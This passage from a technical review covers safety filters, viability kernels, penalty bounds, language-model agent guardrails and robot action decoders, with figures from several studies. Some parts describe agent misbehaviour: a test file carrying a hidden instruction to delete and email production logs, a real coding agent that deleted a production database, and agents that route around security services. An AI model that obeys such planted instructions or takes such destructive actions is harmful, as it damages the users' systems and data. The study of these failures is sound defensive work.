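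Some simple systems don't satisfy it for any H. Take a quantity x that grows at the rate x + u, where the control u lies between −1 and 1, and let failure be x = 2. Above x = 1, no control can stop the growth. The system can avoid failure for up to 6.9 time units from 1.001 and 13.8 from 1.000001, and this time grows without bound as the starting point approaches 1. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani and colleagues observe that smooth models often predict such unbounded survival times, which don't match the behavior of real machines.

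If the assumption holds, a designer can dispense with the filter and penalise failure heavily enough that an optimal policy avoids dead ends by itself. Thomas and colleagues treat a failed system as stuck for ever, with a reward of −C at each step. All other rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as one now. A fatal action can earn at most r_max per step until the failure and −C per step afterwards. After a safe action, the system can earn at least r_min per step for ever. The safe action is always better if

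C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

The published proof is off by one step. The H steps in its assumption start at the dead end, but the fatal action comes one step earlier, so the exponent should be H + 1. The table uses the corrected exponent and gives the smallest sufficient penalty per step for rewards between 0 and 1.

| H | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 215 | 0.67 |
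| 100 | about 42,000 | 1.8 |
| 500 | about 8 × 10²² | 153 |

The required penalty grows exponentially with H because discounting reduces the weight of a distant failure. H counts decisions rather than seconds, so it would rise from 6 to 120 if the braking car chose its acceleration 20 times a second. With γ = 0.9, the required penalty would then rise from about 1.1 to about 340,000 unless the designer also raised γ.

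Massiani and colleagues apply a single penalty p at the moment of failure and also assume a longest possible time to failure. They prove that every optimal policy is safe when p exceeds a finite threshold p*. A penalty above the threshold also leaves the best safe behaviour unchanged, because a policy that never fails never incurs it. For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, their formula gives a threshold of 12.7 if dead ends last at most 10 steps and 177 if they last at most 100. The total discounted penalty in the corrected bound is almost the same, at 11.7 and 176.

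These figures are worst cases, and the penalty needed depends on the task's rewards. If all rewards are zero, any positive penalty is enough. Using γ = 0.6, Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that had to stay within a range of distances from a planet. A reward of 1 for being near the target distance, at any speed, raised the required penalty to 111. Satellites passing the target too fast to avoid failure also received the reward, so the penalty had to outweigh it.

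The result holds only when no risk of failure is allowed. Massiani and colleagues give an example in which failing earns a reward and the policy is allowed a 10% chance of taking the fatal action. Below a penalty of 10, the best policy always fails, and above 10 it never does. At exactly 10, the penalty cancels the reward, so every policy scores the same, including the one that always fails.

The proof also treats each state's value as a separate number. In a neural network, lowering the value of a dead end changes the values of viable states too. Massiani and colleagues say their analysis does not hold in this case and leave open whether any finite penalty still ensures safety.

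### Learning to avoid dead ends during training

Thomas and colleagues tested their penalty with neural networks on four simulated robots, which had to move forward without falling over or, in one case, touching the ground with the head. Their algorithm learns several models of the robot's dynamics, simulates ten steps ahead from recorded states and trains a policy on the results. It matched or exceeded the returns of safe learning methods that use no model, with a fraction of their violations. Some violations remained, and raising the penalty C by hand reduced them substantially but slowed learning.

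Their safety theorem assumes that the set of predictions always contains the true next state and that the algorithm plans for the worst prediction in the set. In the experiments, they averaged over the models instead, since planning for the worst prediction worked less well, probably because it made the agent too cautious to explore. The theorem therefore does not cover the version they tested. The look-ahead should be longer than the longest dead end, but the model's errors compound with every simulated step.

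*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* handles thin data more directly, by treating uncertainty as a kind of failure. The algorithm, Dyna-SAuR, repeats four steps:

1. It fits a group of models to the data collected so far. Where the models disagree, it considers their predictions unreliable.
2. Inside the models, it trains a safety filter to keep the system away from both failure states and unreliable regions for as long as possible.
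3. It trains the control policy with this filter in place and collects new data from the real environment.
4. It refits the models, which usually enlarges the reliable region and lets the next filter permit more.

Because the paper allows random disturbances of any size, the filter is designed to maintain safety only over a finite horizon. The discount factor γ sets the horizon's average length, which is 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 100 steps for γ = 0.99.

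In ten training runs on a cart that had to balance a pole and reach a goal at the edge of its limits, Dyna-SAuR failed at most once per run. On a two-legged walker with 17 state variables, it reduced failures at least a hundredfold compared with the other methods. These counts exclude failures while collecting the initial data. The walker's returns soon stopped improving, and the researchers suggest that the reliable region is hard to enlarge with so many variables. The filter's safety carries over to the real system only as far as the models are accurate in the regions the algorithm considers reliable. The researchers checked this accuracy by experiment.

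### Keeping many safe actions open

A policy that stays just inside the kernel may have only one safe action left, so a small disturbance can push it out. *Viability of Future Actions* shows that entropy regularisation, a common training technique, tends to keep policies away from such states. The technique adds a bonus for randomness, measured as entropy and weighted by a number called the temperature. A policy that avoids dead ends can choose only among viable actions, so with n of them its entropy is at most ln n. In a grid world with four moves, this maximum is 1.39 in open ground but 1.10 next to a cliff, where one move is fatal. The bonus therefore steers the policy towards routes that keep more safe moves available later.

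The bonus weakens the guarantee that penalties give. Under any finite penalty, a policy trained this way gives every action a nonzero probability, including fatal ones. For finite systems without random disturbances, Massiani and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty makes the probability of fatal actions as small as the designer wants. They also prove that the most likely action in each state is safe once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, so a designer can deploy a policy that always takes that action. The threshold depends on the temperature, and any fixed penalty is too small if the temperature is high enough.

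They tested such policies with neural networks, training without disturbances and then adding random noise to the actions. In one test, a pendulum started upright and received more reward the closer it leaned to 40°, an angle its motor was too weak to hold. With noise of up to 70% of the motor's maximum, policies trained at a temperature of 0.1 almost always let the pendulum fall, while those trained at 0.5 kept it up in every run. With noise of up to half the maximum command, a one-legged hopping robot stayed within its limits in 31% of runs at a temperature of 0.1 and 92% at 0.8. The more robust policies received less reward. The pendulum leaned less towards its target, the robot hopped more slowly, and at high temperatures some training runs produced a robot that stood still.

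## Language-model agents: when refusing to act is not safe

A language-model agent is a program that prompts a language model for an action, carries it out through software tools or a machine's controls, and returns the result to the model as text. Its safety filter is usually a *guardrail*, which blocks any model output it classifies as unsafe. This works well for a chatbot, because refusing to explain how to build a bomb harms nobody. But if a car driven by an agent is heading towards an obstacle, blocking the agent's next command leaves the car on course to hit it.

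In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) therefore built ReGuard (short for "recovery guardrail"), which replaces unsafe actions. They tested it in simulations of driving and online shopping.

### Turning text into a state

The filters in the earlier cases mostly took the state as a short list of numbers. A language-model agent receives text, such as a web page or a sentence giving the distance to an obstacle, and a single text may leave out something that matters later. Pandya and colleagues therefore define the agent's state z as an encoding of its latest observations and the actions between them. In the driving test, the text gives the car's position, its heading, and its distances to the obstacles and road edges. The language model converts this text into 370 lists of 1,024 numbers each.

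Failure depends on what happens in the world, however dangerous or harmless the text sounds. The safety margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge when driving, and the budget minus the cart total when shopping. During training, a simulator with access to the true state supplies this margin, but the guardrail receives only the text. The method assumes that each encoding of the text corresponds to one true state. If several states fit the same text, a robust version would have to keep all of them safe.

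### One network that checks and replaces

Let Q(z, a) be the smallest margin the system will have after action a in state z if it acts as safely as possible from then on. This is the braking car's safety value, calculated for an action instead of a state. ReGuard uses it as follows:

1. The agent proposes an action a.
2. If Q(z, a) is positive, the system carries out a.
3. Otherwise, the system carries out the action with the highest Q.

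The same function therefore flags the bad action and supplies the replacement. ReGuard replaces a flagged action with the one that has the highest Q, whereas the pendulum's filter picks the safe action closest to the proposed one. ReGuard does this even if every action has a negative Q, in which case the replacement may not save the system.

A language model scores every token, or piece of a word, it could write next. Pandya and colleagues retrained a small open model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, so that these scores estimate Q. In the driving test, the answer is a single letter meaning right, straight or left, so only three scores matter. For longer answers, the training treats each token as an action but updates the margin only when the answer is complete, because the world doesn't change while the model is writing.

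Training ReGuard by trial and error in the simulator took 66 hours on one graphics card for the driving task. It can then filter other language models without retraining or access to their internal parameters.

### Driving past two obstacles

The simulated car moves at a constant speed and can't brake. According to the prompts, it travels at 10 m/s, has a turning radius of 12 m and makes a decision every half second. It must pass two round obstacles and reach the end of the track without hitting anything or leaving the road. Pandya and colleagues chose this task because they could compute a nearly ideal filter for comparison, and they don't suggest that language models should drive cars.

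In the first test, each recovery policy controlled the car for the whole run.

| Controller | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with access to the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Policy trained on single-step judgements from that filter | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Policy trained on single-step judgements from a language model | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
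| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The two policies trained on single-step judgements both learned from a score for each answer. The one whose scores were based on the ideal filter's choices did almost as well as the filter. The other, scored by a language model that judged whether the action would keep the car safe, failed more than half the time. The weakness was therefore the quality of the judgements, not the focus on single steps, because an accurate judgement of one action already accounts for what can follow.

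GPT-5 was released in August 2025 and the study's other general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5) in 2024, so their results don't show how well models from late 2026 would drive.

ReGuard's weak point is its true-negative rate of 0.56. The researchers measured this by letting proposed actions go ahead and then having ReGuard's recovery policy take over. In the cases where the policy failed to save the car, ReGuard had flagged only 56% of the actions as unsafe and accepted the rest, so it overestimates its ability to recover.

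Yet ReGuard's safety values closely matched those of the filter with access to the true state. Many of the states it misjudged may therefore be policy-relative dead ends, from which a better driver could have escaped. The F-16's ground-collision system avoids this mismatch because it simulates the same manoeuvre it would fly.

### Warnings that come too late

In the second driving test, the guardrails intervened only when their monitors classified an action as unsafe. The test used three open models of increasing size as drivers. The main competitor was based on LlamaGuard, a published guardrail that classifies text as safe or unsafe. Pandya and colleagues trained an equivalent monitor to perform the immediate check, using 200,000 driving examples in which each action was labelled by whether the next state was a failure.

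LlamaGuard has no recovery policy, so the simulation ended when it flagged an action, although a real car would still be on the road after its guardrail refused a command. Ending the simulation gave LlamaGuard the lowest failure rate of all, but it reached the goal no more often than the unfiltered models did.

The researchers then paired the LlamaGuard monitor with the recovery policy that had reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it drove alone. The combination was not much better than no guardrail, because the monitor handed over control too late. ReGuard reached the goal most often with all three models.

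The track's dimensions show how late the warning comes. At the scale used in the prompts, each obstacle is a disc of radius 10 m. On an otherwise open road, a car heading for the centre of the disc must start its tightest turn at least 8.4 m from the edge to avoid it. Suppose the car is 13 m away and the model proposes going straight.

- At 13 m, the next state is 8 m from the obstacle. Nothing has failed, so the single-step monitor accepts the action, although the car will then be in a dead end.
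- At 8 m, the next state is 3 m away, and the monitor accepts again.
- At 3 m, the monitor predicts a crash and hands over to the recovery policy, which cannot prevent it.

The handover had to happen at 13 m. However, Pandya and colleagues didn't report results for the reverse pairing, ReGuard's monitor with the other recovery policy. Those results would have separated the benefit of an earlier warning from the benefit of training the monitor and the policy together.

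Agents that use software tools can also receive warnings too late. In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) describe an agent that reads customer records, saves them to a file and emails a summary that still contains personal data. A check that judges each step separately may approve all three. In their test, a language model that judged one step at a time caught 52.6% of violations. Their monitor, which tracks what the agent has accessed and done so far, caught 94.7% with an 11.8% false-alarm rate.

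Much of that success may come from knowing the type of task. In the full data, all 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs ended in a violation, but only 6 of the other 157 runs did. A rule that flagged every run of the first two types, without looking at the agent's actions, would have caught 97% of the violations and wrongly flagged about 12% of the runs without one. The labels depend mainly on which tools the agent used, so you can't tell from them whether it had removed the personal data before sending the email.

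Dhodapkar and Pishori call a state a "point of no return" if the estimated chance of a violation within five steps exceeds 85%. That estimate reflects how the agent they recorded tends to behave. An agent that has read private data can still decide not to send it, so such a state is at most a dead end relative to the recorded agent's policy.

*DreamGuard* (2026) measures whether a guardrail intervenes before the first hazardous action. This rewards early warnings, but it doesn't establish that a safe continuation still exists when the guardrail intervenes. If it intervenes when the car is 8 m from the obstacle, it acts before the crash but too late to prevent it.

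### Five removals before checkout

In the shopping test, the agent starts with a cart of up to ten items that costs more than its $50 budget, so doing nothing leaves the order over budget. It can remove at most five items before checkout. The test has an exact solution that needs no learning. With r removals left, the agent can still meet the budget if and only if the cart would cost at most $50 without its r most expensive items.

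A cart holds five items at $20 and five at $9, for a total of $145. Removing the five $20 items leaves $45. If the agent removes a $9 item first, the lowest total it can reach with its four remaining removals is $56, for one $20 item and four $9 items. The agent is then in a dead end, even though the total has fallen to $136 and the order won't fail for another four steps.

In the run that Pandya and colleagues describe in detail, Llama-3.1-8B made this kind of mistake and left expensive items in the cart, while ReGuard and GPT-4o removed the right five items. Across all eight carts, ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded on seven (87.5%), and three Llama models each succeeded on four or five (50% to 62.5%). Eight carts are too few to rank the methods reliably, and the results give no evidence that ReGuard is better than a general-purpose model at this task.

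The published margin, budget minus cart total, is also negative at the start if the cart is already over budget. Taken literally, this means the agent has failed before it takes any action. The constraint makes sense only at checkout, when the researchers measured success.

In a third test, ReGuard could only advise a simulated human driver, played by another language model. With advice, the driver reached the goal in 64.2% of runs, up from 44.9% without it, and failed in 25.4%, down from 54.7%. A more stubborn driver, who did the opposite of the advice unless it sounded urgent, reached the goal in 41.6% of runs with advice and 26.4% without.

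The researchers gave ReGuard the correct steering choice in this test, so it only had to decide when to speak and how to persuade the driver. The stubborn driver still failed in 57.1% of runs. A correct replacement action doesn't guarantee a recovery when someone else has to carry it out.

Pandya and colleagues give no formal guarantee that ReGuard is safe. Their method also needs a simulator that reports outcomes reliably, which many agent tasks lack. Each trained guardrail enforces one fixed definition of failure.

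### Asking a language model to look ahead

Without such a simulator, a designer can ask a language model to predict an action's consequences. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested this idea with four models from 2026, including GPT-5.6-Terra and Gemini-3.7-Flash. On office-style computer tasks, requiring agents to check the predicted consequences raised the safety scores of all four models by 2.7 to 10.1 points out of 100. Task completion fell for three of them, by up to 8.4 points, and the agents used about six times as many tokens on average. When agents could choose whether to consult the predictions, safety scores fell for two of the four models.

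Several models missed many more of the risky cases when predicting more than one step ahead, but their overall accuracy stayed fairly stable because most steps were harmless.

Zhao and colleagues also replaced the predictions with real outcomes by first running each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment. Qwen3.5-27B then scored 84.7 on safety, about the same as its 85.1 with ordinary predictions, and violations still occurred later in the runs.

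With the predictions inverted, the same model's safety score rose to 90.1 while its task completion fell to 13.7. The safety score subtracts penalties for violations, so an agent that does very little can score well. LlamaGuard had a similar advantage when the driving simulation stopped, since both measures count inaction as safe.

### A filter with an action that is always safe

In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, Baheri and Wei (2026) explicitly assume that taking no action is safe. Their filter checks *tool calls*, the commands through which an agent reads files, changes permissions or sends email. It represents the state with a few yes-or-no facts that an engineer selects, such as whether the agent has permission to write files.

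One action, HALT, is always available. It ends the task and hands control to a human. Baheri and Wei assume that HALT leads with certainty to a safe final state from every state in which harm has not yet occurred.

This assumption removes dead ends by definition. If we add HALT to the five-state example, the system can stop safely at P and even at R. Every allowed state then belongs to the viability kernel, and the filter no longer has to check whether an escape exists. The remaining danger is that a call does irreversible harm, such as deleting a database, before the agent halts.

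The filter limits the probability of such harm over a task of at most T steps. Let Rₖ(s) be the highest probability of harm within k steps from state s that any controller can cause while using only permitted actions. R₀ is 1 if harm has already occurred and 0 otherwise. For states in which the task is still running,

Rₖ(s) = max over permitted a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Rₖ₋₁(s′),

where the sum covers all possible next states s′ and P gives their probabilities. Rₖ stays at 1 after harm and at 0 after HALT.

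Baheri and Wei assume that the agent picks the most dangerous permitted action at every step, so their bound doesn't depend on the agent's intentions or competence. The earlier recursion for staying safe assumed the best action at each step, which would be pointless here because HALT would make the risk zero everywhere.

The recursion also accumulates small risks over the whole task. If a permitted call does harm 1% of the time and otherwise leaves the state unchanged, R₁ is 1% but R₁₀ is about 9.6%. With a total allowance of 5% for a ten-step task, the filter would have to forbid the call. Limiting the total risk avoids the problem of granting a fresh allowance at every step.

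The true probabilities are unknown, so the filter estimates them from logs and uses the most dangerous values consistent with the data. The main theorem guarantees, at a confidence level the designer chooses, that every controller restricted by the filter has at most the computed probability of causing harm within T steps. The designer can therefore replace the language model without repeating the calculation, as long as the tools, permissions and definition of harm stay the same.

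This approach makes the filter cautious. Suppose a call has two possible outcomes, one of them harmful, and 10,000 logged uses caused no harm. If the system has 100 state-action pairs with uncertain outcomes and the designer wants 95% confidence, the filter must still assume a risk of about 2% per call. It can certify a much lower risk only if the designer can rule out the harmful outcome in advance.

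For calls that appear too rarely in the logs, the filter assumes the worst outcome on the engineer's list. Unlike Wang and Zhang's method, it can therefore block hazards even if the log contains no failures. In the researchers' simulated file system, a filter that relied on the observed frequencies certified zero risk, but an adversary acting through it caused harm every time.

The researchers then placed seven controllers behind one filter in the same file system. One was a scripted program and six used Qwen2.5 models from 2024. Each controller had to get confirmation and then change a production file. In about a quarter of the runs, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. The table shows results for four of the controllers, as percentages of 150 runs per controller.

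| Controller | Harm, no filter | Harm, filter | Task done, no filter | Task done, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted program | 0 | 0 | 99.3 | 99.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 78.7 | 0 | 3.3 | 38.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 20.7 | 0 | 55.3 | 55.3 |

None of the 1,050 filtered runs ended in harm. But with 150 runs per controller, this shows with 95% confidence only that each controller's true rate of harm is below about 2%. The result also depends on the engineer's list of facts capturing everything in the agent's history that affects what a call does. Baheri and Wei's statistical test can expose a bad list but can't prove that a list is complete.

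The 3-billion-parameter model did better with the filter because the filter blocked a bad call and let the model try again, halting only after it had blocked four calls in a row. The model had tried to change permissions before obtaining confirmation. After the filter blocked that call, the model asked for confirmation, which an immediate HALT would have prevented. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) uses a similar procedure. The agent receives an explanation of the problem and can either refuse the task or propose a new call for checking.

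Second attempts have risks too. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) examines agents that work around a failed security service and thereby lose the protection it provided. The paper proposes carrying the security requirements over to the new plan and checking them again just before any sensitive action.

### When stopping midway does harm

The assumption that HALT is always safe fits rules that only forbid things. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves that blocking an action cannot break such a rule as long as the block has no effect on the world, a condition that fails for a moving car.

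Other rules require something to happen, such as Ray's example, "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". A filter that checks each action just before it happens can't enforce this rule. Once it allows the payment, it can't take the money back if the confirmation never comes. If it blocks the payment, it also stops agents that would have sent the confirmation.

*Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar failure in which an agent refunds a customer but the confirmation email fails, so the customer never hears about the refund.

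Stopping partway through a data migration can do more damage. Suppose an agent has to convert 10,000 order amounts from euros to cents, in ten batches of 1,000, before the shop switches to new software. If the agent stops after four batches, the old software will read the 4,000 converted amounts as a hundred times too large, and the new software would read the other 6,000 as a hundred times too small. Each batch was authorised, and stopping would have been harmless before the first batch or after the last.

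Halfway through the conversion, the agent can reach a safe state only by finishing or reversing it. Both require changing thousands of rows at once, so a cautious guardrail may block them and thereby create a dead end.

A designer could define halting during a migration as harm in Baheri and Wei's filter. But the filter must always permit HALT, and its recursion computes risk as if the agent picks the worst permitted action, so any plan that starts the migration would get a high risk. The designer would need a predictive safety filter instead. Its terminal safe set would contain the untouched database and the fully converted one, so it would allow the first batch only if a complete plan led to one of them.

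The designer can also make HALT safe by running all ten batches as one database *transaction*, which takes effect completely or not at all. If the agent stops early, the database discards the unfinished changes. This restores the amounts, but it can't undo emails the agent has already sent. Zhai (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sorts agents' actions into those that can be safely repeated, those that can be reversed, those that can be compensated for, and those that allow none of these.

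Whether an action is reversible also depends on the system that carries it out. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) point out in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* that database systems differ in whether a transaction can include changes to table structure. In their experiments with small language models and default settings, permanent loss of original data ranged from none on Apache Cassandra, which takes a snapshot before deleting a table, to 11% of trials on Valkey. The Valkey figure is partly due to how the researchers had arranged their data.

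They also describe a real case from February 2026, when a coding agent working on an infrastructure migration deleted a company's production database and its automatic snapshots. The agent could not undo the deletion, but the data was restored a day later from a copy held by the hosting provider.

Even a well-timed HALT may not stop everything the agent has started. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that the agent may have passed work to other agents or scheduled tasks for later, and that some tasks may start because the agent has stopped. A shutdown therefore has to find and cancel this work too.

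According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to halt "in a safe state" but doesn't specify what counts as one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) goes beyond halting and makes whoever controls an agent's environment responsible for reversing the agent's effects when necessary. For the half-finished migration, that would mean saving a copy of the original amounts before the first batch runs.

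## Household robots choosing among likely actions

A household robot can usually stop halfway across a room without harming anyone, whereas an agent that stops halfway through a database migration can do damage. But the stopped robot leaves its task unfinished, so Nguyen and colleagues judge a robot's action by whether the robot can still finish its task safely afterwards.

A vision-language-action policy is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction such as "navigate to an apple" into a probability for each possible next action. Here the policy is frozen, meaning that nobody retrains it, but the *decoder*, the program that uses these probabilities to pick an action, can change. An ordinary decoder draws an action at random according to the probabilities, so it picks likely actions more often.

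The tests use Safety-CHORES, a set of simulated household tasks designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, introduced in *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). A wheeled robot with an arm must find an object (ObjectNav), pick one up (PickUp) or do both in turn (Fetch). It has 20 actions, including small movements and declaring the task finished. The simulator adds to a safety cost when, for example, the robot keeps colliding in a tight corner, hits something it saw earlier but no longer has in view, or knocks a knife off the edge of a table. Unlike the braking car, this robot can break a rule and carry on, so the total cost measures how safe a run was.

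### A dead end for one policy

Nguyen and colleagues call an action a *safe dead end* if it passes the local safety check but leaves the frozen policy with no chance of completing the task within its safety budget.

*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) uses the same benchmark but a stricter criterion, the true dead end. It calls a state infeasible if every policy starting there eventually breaks a constraint.

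In one ObjectNav run, a robot looking for an apple got stuck, and its policy kept trying to drive forward. The run ended without the apple, at a safety cost of 23. With the decoder that Nguyen and colleagues propose, the robot took the same first 68 actions, then turned and backed away instead of repeating some of the failed moves. It reached the apple at a safety cost of 11, which shows that the place where the policy failed was not a true dead end. Nguyen and colleagues selected this run as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such escapes happen.

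Networks of this kind normally give every action at least a tiny probability, so if any sequence of the 20 actions could finish the task safely in time, the policy would produce it, though very rarely. If "no chance" is taken literally, then, no other controller with the same actions could finish safely in time from a safe dead end either. In practice, a weak policy has a tiny chance of finishing instead of none, which makes little difference to a robot with one attempt.

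### From whole runs to the next action

The ideal decoder would weigh every way the run could continue. Nguyen and colleagues derive its rule as follows:

1. List every possible continuation, assuming that the frozen policy makes all the choices. Each consists of a next action a and a future ξ, and its probability is π(a) · p(ξ | a), where π(a) is the policy's probability for a.
2. Delete the continuations that don't complete the task or that exceed the safety budget.
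3. Multiply the probability of each remaining one by exp(βR − λC), where R is its reward, C is its safety cost, and β and λ set how much each counts.
4. For each action, add up the weights of all the remaining continuations that begin with it.

Within each sum, π(a) is the same for every continuation, and so are the parts of the reward and cost that the action alone determines. Taking these common factors out of the sum gives

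score(a) = π(a) · exp(βR_now(a) − λC_now(a)) · Z(a),

where

Z(a) = Σ p(ξ | a) · exp(βR_later(ξ) − λC_later(ξ)),

and the sum covers only safe, successful futures. Z is the *feasible-future mass*. If β and λ are zero, it is simply the probability that the frozen policy will finish safely after action a. Costs that depend on chance, such as a collision during the move itself, belong to the "later" part.

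The rule needs at least one action with a positive Z, so it gives no recommendation when the task is impossible and every score is zero. Zhang and colleagues tested policies on tasks that were almost impossible to complete. A policy trained only for task success had an average safety cost of 71.68, mostly from repeated risky behaviour such as collisions. Their safety-trained policy averaged 2.20, and often explored cautiously for a while before it largely stopped moving.

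### Four ways across a room

Suppose a robot has to fetch a mug from across a room. It can drive through a group of vases, enter a narrow gap where this policy always gets stuck, or go around the sofa on either the cluttered side or the clear side. The probabilities in the table come from an example by Nguyen and colleagues. For simplicity, reward and cost have no weight here, so a local check that rules out driving through the vases replaces the middle factor.

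| Action | Policy's probability | Passes local check | Chance of finishing safely afterwards | Product | Share after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the vases | 16/27 | no | not needed | 0 | 0 |
| Into the gap | 8/27 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Round the cluttered side | 2/27 | yes | 1/4 | 1/54 | 1/3 |
| Round the clear side | 1/27 | yes | 1 | 1/27 | 2/3 |

If the decoder takes the policy's most probable action, the robot drives through the vases. With the local check added, the robot takes the gap, which has 8/11 of the remaining probability. If the decoder also removes dead ends but doesn't compare the remaining futures, the robot goes round the cluttered side. It goes round the clear side only under the full rule, which includes that comparison.

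If the decoder draws at random instead of taking the highest score, the robot finishes safely about 14% of the time with the local check alone and 75% of the time with the full rule.

The full rule does not always pick the safest action, because its choice also depends on how likely the policy is to take each action. If the policy were five times as likely to choose the cluttered side as the clear one, the rule would send the robot round the cluttered side, where it fails three times out of four. The rule can even pick an action that leaves a one-in-a-thousand chance of safe completion, if the policy is likely enough to choose it. The rule excludes an action regardless of the policy only when the action's Z is exactly zero.

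Z also assumes that the frozen policy makes every later choice, although the decoder can correct it. An action can therefore look unrecoverable even when the policy could still recover with the decoder's corrections.

### What VICS-G does instead

A robot can't calculate Z while it is moving, because that would require simulating a great many futures for every action. Nguyen and colleagues therefore built an approximation called VICS-G, a generic version of "viability-corrected sampling", which works as follows:

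1. It draws an action from the policy, as usual.
2. A gate checks whether this action repeats one that has just failed or caused a collision, ends the task too early or breaks an explicit prohibition. If not, the robot carries it out.
3. Otherwise, VICS-G collects the policy's 12 most likely actions as well as the one drawn. It drops any that fail its safety and feasibility checks or that are more than about 400 times less likely than the favourite. The last limit loosens if the robot seems to be searching without finding anything new.
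4. It scores the remaining actions by adding the logarithm of the policy's probability, a local safety score and a small term that stands in for Z.
5. If the winner passes a final check, it replaces the original action. If it fails, or if no candidate is left, the robot carries out the original action.

The limit in the third step keeps the robot close to situations like those in its policy's training demonstrations. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) points out that a filter's corrections can take a robot into situations missing from those demonstrations, where the policy becomes unreliable. A filter can thus cause a policy-relative dead end by replacing an action the policy could have continued from.

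The stand-in for Z gives each type of movement a fixed bonus or penalty, counts how often the robot has used the same action in its last five moves, and penalises repeating one that has just failed. It does not predict anything. Suppose the robot has tried to drive forward five times, the last attempt ended in a harmful collision, and nothing new has come into view. With the published coefficients, the stand-in makes turning about 3.6 times more competitive against driving forward, while the local safety score, which also penalises repetition and failed moves, makes it about 260 times more competitive. In this case, the local score therefore does more than the stand-in to favour turning.

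The gate is the weak point. In the mug example, the robot's first move into the gap has not failed before, so the gate accepts it and the decoder never compares it with the safe routes. The gate opens only after moves inside the gap start to fail. That may be early enough if the robot can back out, as it did in the apple run, but otherwise the gate reacts too late, as did the single-step monitors used on language-model driving agents.

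Nguyen and colleagues prove that when the gate opens and the replacement goes ahead, VICS-G picks an action close to the best one it kept, provided that its scores are accurate enough and rank some viable action above every remaining dead end. They did not measure how accurate the scores are. The proof covers only one decision, and errors could build up over a run. It also does not protect against a dead end that the gate accepts.

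A gate can instead predict how much progress the policy's own plan will make, then decide whether to search for alternatives. *Look Ahead* (2026) tests such a gate on a simulated pushing task. In the reported tests, the gate kept or improved the success rate and saved computing time, while larger searches did not consistently help. However, the gate relies on a simulator and on exact progress information, which a robot in a house would not have.

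### Less harm or more finished tasks

Nguyen and colleagues tested VICS-G on the three tasks with two frozen policies, one trained for task success (*base*) and one also trained for safety (*safe*). They compared it with the policy alone and with RCD, a decoder that uses only local safety. RCD applies the same local score as VICS-G, but at every step and without a gate. It is modelled on a method from *Constrained Decoding for Robotics Foundation Models* (2025) that makes a robot's actions obey rules that must hold at every moment. Each decoder ran on the same 160 to 200 episodes per setting.

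| Setting | Cost: policy alone | Cost: VICS-G | Cost: RCD | Success: policy alone | Success: VICS-G | Success: RCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickUp, base | 1.66 | 1.63 | 0.93 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 77.5% |
| PickUp, safe | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 92.5% | 93.1% | 85.0% |
| ObjectNav, base | 7.97 | 3.39 | 0.93 | 78.0% | 75.5% | 67.5% |
| ObjectNav, safe | 1.12 | 0.86 | 0.26 | 85.0% | 85.0% | 81.5% |
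| Fetch, base | 15.05 | 10.78 | 2.97 | 48.8% | 51.2% | 30.8% |
| Fetch, safe | 3.47 | 3.01 | 1.74 | 57.0% | 55.8% | 36.6% |

VICS-G lowered the average safety cost in all six settings, by between 1.9% and 57.5%, and its success rate stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the policy's. The smallest reduction was five units of cost over 160 episodes. The researchers tuned the decoder on about a tenth of the same episodes, and they present these results as descriptive.

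RCD cut the cost further, by 36% to 88%, but its success rate fell by 3.5 to 20.3 percentage points. Its runs were also shorter, which its scoring formula may explain. After a failed move that causes a collision and one unit of cost, the formula lowers the score of every movement by at least 3 but does not lower the score for ending the task, so ending becomes at least 20 times more likely relative to any movement. VICS-G normally allows the robot to end a task only when the target is in view and close by.

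Shorter runs explain only part of RCD's lower cost, because its cost per step was also 29% to 85% lower than the policy's. VICS-G has a gate, a limit on unlikely actions and a rule about ending, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of considering the future.

Retraining had a larger effect than decoding. In all three tasks, the safety-trained policy alone had a lower cost and a higher success rate than the base policy with VICS-G. But Zhang and colleagues needed 15 to 25 million simulated steps for that training, while VICS-G needs none. VICS-G also lowered the cost of the safety-trained policy. Tayal and Nambi extended retraining with a learned estimate of whether any policy could stay safe. On Fetch, their policy succeeded without violations in 49% of runs, compared with 34% for a policy trained with Zhang and colleagues' method.

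A second version of the decoder, VICS-S, adds task-specific rules, such as not grasping too early. On Fetch, it raised the base policy's success rate by 3.5 points and cut its cost by 46%. With the safety-trained policy, it also had the highest success rate, but its cost was 38% higher than that of the policy alone.

### Removing the look-ahead term

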